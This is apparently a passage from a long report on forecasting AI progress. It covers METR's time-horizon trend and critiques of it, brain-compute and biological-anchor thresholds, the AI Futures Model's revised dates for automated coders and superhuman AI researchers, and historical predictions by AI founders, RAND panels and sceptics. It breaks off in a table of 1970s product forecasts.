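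Cotra also doubted that the measure would still make sense at such lengths. Debugging one failing test might take an hour, and two people can't usefully share the work, but a team can divide a project of several months into smaller jobs. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

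### Too few long tasks

Most objections to the individual horizons concern the long end of the suite. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, so METR's researchers estimated the length of the other 26. No task took more than 30 hours. In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) found that four-fifths of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are also more likely to be too high than too low, which makes the strongest models look better than they are.

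The logistic curve also distorts the estimates. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and fitting those failures flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR refitted the curve as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better on some tasks and no worse on the rest.

In separate checks, METR corrected statistically for errors in task length and excluded the tasks it had published, which might have appeared in a model's training data. Neither change much affects the estimates for models from early 2025, so the original trend line still gives about 3.2 hours for February 2026. But the estimates for Opus 4.6 fall considerably.

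| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Compared with the original line |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 hours | 3.8 times higher |
| Corrected for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes | 2.4 times higher |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 2.3 times higher |
| Both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1.7 times higher |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR thinks the high scores on them were legitimate. The last row is therefore a harsh estimate, but even it implies that the horizon had doubled in less than five months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original trend line was too slow under any of these choices, though it is uncertain by how much.

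*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, made horizons 28–47% longer. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. It also depends on which tasks are in the suite. METR's January revision of the suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

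*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether an hour of human time always represents the same difficulty for an AI. Using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may account for some of the rapid growth in time horizons from GPT-4 (about 3.5 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (an hour), but not for the later growth from one hour to twelve, which falls outside that range.

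Adding long tasks is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of work. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the existing, incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years. The commenter expects the work to grow exponentially with task length while the results become less meaningful, because most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not self-contained.

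### Checkable tasks and work inside companies

METR only uses tasks that a program can score, and AI has improved fastest at this kind of work. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for answers that a program can check, which suits coding and mathematics. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

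Kwa and colleagues had looked for this problem in 2025. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or the environment kept changing. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This supported the estimated growth rate but suggested that the horizons overstated what models could do on messier tasks.

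METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers mark the results, and the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

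The day after the update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compared the trend with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimated that METR would have found 80% horizons for the companies' models 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI reported for its real internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. The ratios rose to 133 and 177 when Naam used the strongest model available on 1 September, which he estimated had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Those ratios imply horizons for real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would suggest.

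The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer comparison because they use the same models on both sides. Naam responds to three objections to the comparison in an addendum.

Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which might not be the best measure. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes this kind of conversion, which fits past METR horizons to index scores and uses the fit to estimate a new model's horizon. The fit is extremely close for 50% horizons but less so for the 80% horizons that Naam used. The 26.7 hours for September is also close to the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite at the start of the year, so it relies on extending the fit to horizons that METR had barely been able to measure.

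Another objection is that Anthropic, for which Naam has little data, may be far ahead. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. That would be surprising if the company's models could reliably handle only ten-minute jobs. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, as Naam complains, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

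The last is that real work includes impossible tasks. If 10% of the jobs in a company's data were impossible, an AI would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, it could not reach 80% at any task length.

The choice of an 80% success rate also matters, because the 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope *β*. With a 50% horizon of ten hours and a *β* of 0.86, the 80% horizon is about two hours. With the same 50% horizon, if *β* is 0.3 because the agent often fails short jobs for reasons unrelated to length, the 80% horizon is about six minutes. A 33-fold gap at 80% can therefore go with a much smaller gap at 50%, though the larger gap would still matter to an employer who needs reliable work.

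Part of the gap may also arise because a task's measured length depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI agents on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers to make the same fixes. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by the time their own engineers need, adjusting for this difference alone would reduce the ratios of 33 and 41 to between about 2 and 8.

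None of these points eliminates the gap, and METR's own results on judgement tasks fit Naam's view that benchmarks favour clear-cut work. The finding about growth is the more serious challenge to extrapolation. With a constant gap, AI would only reach a given task length later in real work than on the benchmark, but a widening gap would mean that the benchmark's doubling time does not apply to real work. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is widening, especially as Kwa and colleagues had found similar growth on messy and tidy tasks.

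The 2025 extrapolation correctly predicted that the horizon would keep growing exponentially but underestimated the rate. Someone who used it in March 2025 to forecast when AI could complete a day-long, well-specified programming task half the time would have predicted late 2026, about nine months too late. Forecasting when an engineer could hand over a day of ordinary work and expect it back finished also requires an assumption about how benchmark hours convert to hours of real work. On Naam's figures, assuming that they are equal was wrong by a factor of more than 30 for OpenAI's and Google's models.

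## Turning a trend into a date for human-level AI

To predict when human-level AI will arrive, forecasters usually pick a measurable quantity, decide how much of it human-level AI would require, and extend its past trend to find the year it reaches that threshold. Besides ordinary extrapolation, this method relies on a conversion assumption, the choice of threshold, that nobody can fully check until human-level AI exists.

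### Hardware to match a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his threshold on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) he reasoned that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. A similar comparison in *Mind Children* (1988) had given him 10¹³.

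In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a low estimate and calculated a high one of about 10¹⁷ from the number of synapses in the brain and how often they signal. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶. He used 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

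| Forecast | Operations a second | Machine | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | 2003 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 computer | By 2030 | About 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Affordable computer | 2020s | About 2025 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
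| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | 2019 | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Fastest supercomputer | 2010 | 2011 |

The dates in the last column are based on the standard supercomputer speed test and, for cheap machines, the speed of graphics cards in 32-bit arithmetic. Moravec and Bostrom made good predictions. Kurzweil was nearly right about supercomputers but far too optimistic about cheap machines, since $1,000 in 2019 bought about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, roughly 1,500 times less than he expected. He had wrongly assumed that the doubling time of price-performance would keep getting shorter.

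The hardware arrived without human-level AI. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ operations a second seven years before AlexNet started the current boom in neural networks. All three men knew that software would have to follow. Kurzweil allowed ten years for it and predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. He and Bostrom expected much of the software to come from studying how the brain works. Developers instead trained networks on huge collections of text and images, and training takes far more computation than running the finished network. A machine performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would have needed about 100 years to train GPT-3.

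Moravec and Kurzweil were right, though, that progress in AI would depend on computing power. Moravec observed in 1998 that a typical AI project's computing power had stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, and argued that AI improved as fast as its researchers got better hardware. Many of their contemporaries thought a lack of ideas was holding AI back. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, wrote that computers had been fast enough thirty years earlier, if only people had known how to program them. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass a strict version of the Turing test by 2029.

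### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, moved the threshold from the computation needed to run a mind to the computation needed to train one. The report forecast "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning software with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra interpreted this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, to 20–30% a year. She estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and compared that with how many the richest developer could afford in each later year.

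The report started from an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Joseph Carlsmith had reached that figure in a separate study for Open Philanthropy, with a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra then considered six "anchors", or ways of using biology to estimate how much computation training would require, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight |
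|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
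| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

The last 10% covered the chance that none of these would be enough. The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more.

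The three neural-network anchors received most of the weight in the forecast. They assume that a transformative model would be about as large as the brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. They differ in their horizon, which is the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change in the model's behaviour was an improvement. Feedback is almost immediate when writing a sentence but may take years when running a company. Each horizon class is about a thousand times longer than the one before, so it raises the training requirement by about the same factor.

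Cotra combined three trends to forecast the supply of computation. Hardware price-performance would double about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit. OpenAI had measured much faster progress in image recognition, but Cotra thought researchers would improve more slowly towards a goal they couldn't yet test directly. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached about 1% of US economic output.

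Together these assumptions gave a median date of about 2050. Cotra considered medians from 2040 to 2080 defensible, depending on the inputs.

The report's forecast of compute supply has held up well. It started from roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. If that figure doubled twice by 2025, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. In 2022, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, less than GPT-4 cost in 2023.

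In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. She did so partly because she had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research might be enough, since it could bring about the rest, and that such an AI might need only short-horizon training. In late 2023 she put the automation of nearly all remote jobs at about 2036. That is a different milestone, so the two dates are only roughly comparable.

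### How the threshold moves the date

A simplified version of Cotra's calculation shows how much depends on the anchor. Suppose that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, that algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, and that spending doubles every 2 years. Doubling rates add, so the combined doubling time *d* is

d = 1 / (1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) ≈ 0.77 years

The 2025 starting point is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is multiplied by 4 for five years of better algorithms to give 1.6 × 10²⁷ in 2020 terms. Raising the threshold by three orders of magnitude requires about 10 more doublings (log₂ 1,000), which adds 7.7 years if spending keeps doubling. But eight doublings would take spending from $1 billion to $256 billion, close to 1% of US output, by 2041. If spending then grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, the doubling time for algorithm-adjusted compute rises to about 1.2 years,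 and three orders of magnitude take nearly twelve years.

| Training requirement (2020 algorithms) | Date at these rates | Date if training compute grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2032 | 2028 |
| 10³³ FLOP | 2040 | 2032 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2051 | 2036 |

The last column starts from Grok 4 and uses Epoch AI's growth rate for training compute since 2020, with the same rate of algorithmic progress. It ignores the limit on spending, which this growth would reach by about 2031, so its last two dates are too early unless investors spend much more than Cotra assumed. With compute growing 5-fold a year and the same algorithmic progress, an error of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by less than four years.

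The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so a forecaster could get almost any date this century by choosing among them. The median date depends on the weight given to each anchor, and Cotra set those weights by judgement.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that evolution and engineers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to how much the other needs. His example was that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts.

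Yudkowsky also argued that the computation required depends on what researchers know. They might need far less than the brain uses if they understand enough, and they might fail with any amount if they understand too little. Cotra's report assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce the computation required from a 2020 baseline. Yudkowsky expected human-level AI to come from methods that nobody had yet invented, so he saw no reason why the computation they needed should be close to an estimate made this way. He pointed to Moravec's 1988 forecast as an earlier failure of the same method. He also noted that 2050 was thirty years away, in keeping with an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future. When pressed on whether Cotra's dates were too early or too late, he said they were too late.

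Holden Karnofsky, who had helped lead the work at Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report mainly to put an upper bound on the date. He argued that if training runs grew as large as the anchors required, it would be surprising if AI were still far from human level, and that a new insight could only make the date earlier. On this reading, Yudkowsky's argument about unknown methods means the report's median is too late, but the report is still useful.

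Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher on AI timelines, had already defended the comparison with biology in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). Engineers understood little about how birds flew, and their aircraft worked differently, but powered flight arrived soon after engines matched birds' power-to-weight ratio. A biological benchmark may be a fair guide to when a technology becomes possible even if the machine doesn't copy the animal.

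Yudkowsky has since been supported on the direction of the error, and Cotra has revised her forecast the same way. Events give less support to the claim that computing power is a poor guide to timing, since the systems that prompted her revision came from the growth in training compute that the report had projected. Yudkowsky's own forecast is hard to score because he gave no median in 2021. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, he guessed that scaling it up would not be enough for AGI and that reaching AGI would take surprisingly long.

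### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027* and that Kokotajlo now leads, set its thresholds by what AI can do inside an AI company instead of by comparison with the brain. Its first milestone is the automated coder, reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

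The first version used METR's time horizons to set the threshold. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. His estimate of the doubling time had fallen from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At 4 months a doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

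Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. Some expect each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last, because a person who can do a two-year project can usually do a four-year one. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour and the threshold is 2,000 hours, or one working year. Reaching the threshold takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at a constant 4 months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 27 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. Tripling the threshold adds six months in the constant case and two in the accelerating one. In this example the shape of the curve matters more than the threshold, and past data can hardly show which shape is right.

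By August 2026 the authors had two more ways to estimate a date. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that the automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

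| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Date for the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift at the automated coder is 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Uplift in August 2026 is 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Uplift in August 2026 is 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |

The present uplift therefore mattered more than the final one, but estimates of it were poor. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in an April survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned how much such a survey could show, asking how it was worded and how long people spent on their answers. A controlled experiment with software developers found a much lower uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but this was probably an underestimate because some developers refused to take part, not wanting to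 work without AI.

The third route combines an exponential curve with a guess at how much a company would be earning when it reached the automated coder. The curve relates scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the annual revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

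Each author ran the model by all three routes and combined the results using personal weights. All gave uplift the most weight, because the uplift of an automated coder is easier to estimate than its time horizon or its developer's revenue, and because they think uplift minus 1 grows closer to exponentially than the time horizon does. The time horizon's main advantage is that it is easier to measure.

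Kokotajlo found it encouraging that the three routes gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. They also adjusted the model's output by judgement. Brendan Halstead lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, to allow for problems that the model left out.

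### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) directly tested one part of the model. A small team spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

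On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the main figure to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump and otherwise steady progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading untenable.

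Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can check the growth in scores against public models, but they have to trust the 80% figure.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If algorithms contributed half of the earlier growth and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, the pace of algorithmic progress has to triple for the pace of overall progress to double. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, it has to rise to 2.5 times its earlier rate.

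Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which raises the requirement. Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold uplift is needed in total, close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report for its internal models. If Kokotajlo's uplift-based forecast had started from an uplift of 10 in November instead of 2 in August, its date for the automated coder would have been about April 2027.

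### The miss and the revised dates

Lifland and colleagues calculated that the assessment implied a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, since 80% of a 0.9 increase is roughly 0.7. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of at least a 1.7-fold acceleration by November at under 4%. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast of an event that happened, that earns a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. If the 1.4 figure for all developers is more accurate for Anthropic, the acceleration due to AI would be only about 1.3-fold, and the forecast might have been sound.

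Other well-informed people also expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Lifland and colleagues considered wrong parameter values and structural flaws as explanations for the model's failure, but reached no firm conclusion. They infer that each extra point on the capabilities index must recently have added more uplift than earlier points did. A model that assumed the old relationship would have been too slow even if it had predicted the capability trend exactly. The error therefore came mainly from how the model converted test scores into an effect on research.

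Their new forecasts are for the "superhuman AI researcher", a later milestone than the automated coder. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. They all now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

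| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's skill at choosing what research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
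| Trend in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date has the weakest basis. The authors discarded every simulated run that disagreed with the November estimate, so the median comes from combinations of inputs they had considered unlikely three months earlier. The date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. The other methods extend recent trends, and most leave out further speed-ups from automation. They agree to within about a year, but several depend on Anthropic's data, so a bias in that data would affect all of those.

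The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but objects that the assessment is evidence only about automating AI research. It doesn't show whether automated researchers would quickly produce AI that excels at everything else, which may require data from other fields that nobody can collect quickly. He also suspects that part of the speed-up came from more computing power for experiments, since METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute. If so, progress depends more on money and chips, and less on AI speeding up its own development, than the 2027 dates assume.

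The definition of the target can matter as much in forecasts based on judgement as in those based on trends. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all labour.

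## Predictions of machine abilities and products

The founders of AI gave dates from judgement alone, long before anyone extrapolated computing power to a date for human-level AI. Most of those dates have passed, so they can be checked, along with the products that expert panels expected and the abilities that sceptics thought out of reach.

### The founders' dates

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, but in 1980 they could do very little of it. He was more accurate about which jobs people would keep longest than about the date, since people still do nearly all the work on building sites and hospital wards. He also expected people to keep some kinds of open-ended problem-solving, but their lead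 there has shrunk a great deal.

Muehlhauser traced the original texts and found that I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, changed his predicted date for advanced machine intelligence several times. In 1959 Good expected a really useful artificial brain in twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he said 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970 his estimate moved sixteen years later, and no such machine had been built by 2004, when his last range ended.

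Good argued that a machine of this kind would design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of progress. METR has found that AI now accounts for much of the speed-up at Anthropic, which is an early sign of that mechanism, decades after the dates Good gave. He was wrong about the order of events. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard, and that reaching the intelligence of a baby, and then of Newton, would be mostly a matter of expense. Language models passed university exams before any robot could move around as capably as a lizard.

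Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but they had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. That prediction was false in the 1990s but is much closer to true now, after two generations.

The 1970 *Life* quotation, which predicted a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, should not count against Minsky, though it would be a far worse miss. He denied saying it, and Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said the reporter described demonstrations that never took place. Minsky later said that he had agreed at the time with John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent machine in "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's use of that line back only to 1981, so nobody knows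 what he would have said in 1970. McCarthy's own version in 1977 was five to 500 years, a range so wide that it could hardly be wrong and was no use for planning.

### RAND's automation panel

The automation panel in RAND's 1964 study considered 25 developments, which the report lists by the median year the panel expected. A machine that scores above 150 on an IQ test is eighteenth, with a median of 1990, so the panel expected the 17 developments listed before it by 1990.

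Some of those developments arrived in time, including electronic credit checks in shops and computer searches of legal texts. The panel also expected machine translation with correct grammar, automatic interpretation of medical symptoms, and widespread use of robots as household servants and refuse collectors, but these were not ready by then. The successful predictions involved storing, finding and sending records, while the failed ones required a machine to understand language or act in an untidy physical setting. The IQ machine was about thirty years late, since no program could handle general questions in printed English until the 2020s.

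Below the IQ machine, the panel listed automatic highways with car autopilots, and newspapers printed in the home by a remote facsimile service. The panel foresaw the demand for electronic newspapers, but when readers began getting them in the 1990s, they read them on screens rather than as facsimile printouts.

### Licklider's network and RCA's count

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made one of the most successful forecasts of the period in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Computers then processed punched cards in batches, and a user might wait hours for a result. Licklider expected people and computers to work on problems together in real time, and he imagined a network of centres for this work in ten to fifteen years. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, connected its first computers in 1969.

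Licklider's 1960 forecast could not have come from extending a trend line, because there was no quantity to extend at the time. He also helped it come true. From 1962 he ran the US defence research office that paid for much of the early work on interactive computing and later built ARPANET.

Licklider was also careful about AI. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little military thinking on their own before 1980. That left about fifteen years for people to use computers as partners, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", and people have now used them this way for more than sixty years.

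In 1968 the electronics company RCA predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000, according to *Prediction Problems*, a university web page. The page gives an estimate of 45 million for 1989, already about 200 times RCA's figure. RCA had assumed that computers would remain large, expensive machines that needed skilled operators. Moore's 1965 prediction of home computers gave no date but was a much better guide. The page may not be fully reliable, since it also repeats well-known quotations about invention and computers that historians consider apocryphal.

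### What the sceptics got right

In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". RAND's science panel had recently predicted reliable weather forecasts in 1975 and automated translators even sooner. The committee was right about translation good enough to publish for about fifty years, until neural networks made translations fluent around 2016. But by 1970 the US Air Force was already using a program's rough translations to skim Russian documents.

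The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a broader attack in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), also for RAND. He argued that programs built from explicit rules had done well on simple problems but would not extend to language or pattern recognition, where people rely on context and a sense of what matters. Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, judged the report largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Rule-based programs never mastered open-ended language. But Dreyfus often wrote that such tasks were impossible for a "digital computer", which was wrong, because neural networks running on digital computers now do them.

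James Lighthill, a mathematician, reviewed AI for the British government in 1973. His main technical point was that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. This held for decades, though programs such as AlphaGo later got round it by learning which possibilities were worth examining. In a televised debate in 1973, Lighthill also argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage, and he was right for around fifty years.

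Other sceptics made poor predictions. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that computers cannot have the intuition that translation needs, and that a theorem in mathematical logic rules out machine intelligence. He also seemed to argue that machines could not learn, though he conceded that some programs already learned to play games.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was neither a sceptic nor an enthusiast, and he came closest to predicting how machines would eventually do these things. In 1961 he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed functions together and no single component had an easily described job. This describes a neural network fairly well, although today's networks run on conventional chips. In 1963 he wrote that research on simulated neurons had a long-range future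 but would probably produce few spectacular results for a decade or two. He expected remarkable advances over the same period from the rival approach, programs that follow rules of thumb, but this was too hopeful.

Shannon also saw a weakness in each way of forecasting. He wrote that people tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their forecasts are too conservative. Forecasts based on past trends miss sudden changes of kind, as when someone predicts faster trains and overlooks the aeroplane.

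The sceptics also influenced the outcome. The US government stopped funding machine translation after the 1966 report, and Britain ended support for AI at all but two universities after Lighthill's. Research money for neural networks nearly disappeared after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple networks had severe limits. More funding might have brought rough translation sooner, but it could hardly have brought fluent translation much sooner, because that needed far more computing power than anyone had before the 2010s.

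### Surveys and product forecasts of the 1970s

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported a 1972 survey that asked 67 computer scientists when they expected human-level machines. The 27% who expected them within twenty years had been proved wrong by 1992, and the 32% who chose twenty to fifty years had been proved wrong by 2022. The 42% who chose more than fifty years were right, but the median respondent was in the middle group. Michie did not ask how confident people were, so nobody can calculate Brier scores.

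Researchers at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute then forecast particular products in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973). These forecasts were much bolder than the view in their abstract that machines were "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought.

They drew up a list of 21 products for a workshop and a survey, both described in IEEE Spectrum (1974). Workshop participants played consultants to an imaginary company that had already hired the best AI researchers and was choosing what to sell. They agreed that 13 of the products were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years. Separately, 41 AI experts answered a Delphi survey, in which each person saw the group's answers before revising their own. The table compares seven of the expected prototype dates with what happened.

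| Product | Prototype expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot that sees and handles parts | About 1980 | 1979, when General Motors' CONSIGHT picked parts off a conveyor |
| Identification by fingerprint, voice or face | Late 1970s | Fingerprints around 1980, faces as well as people can by 2014 |
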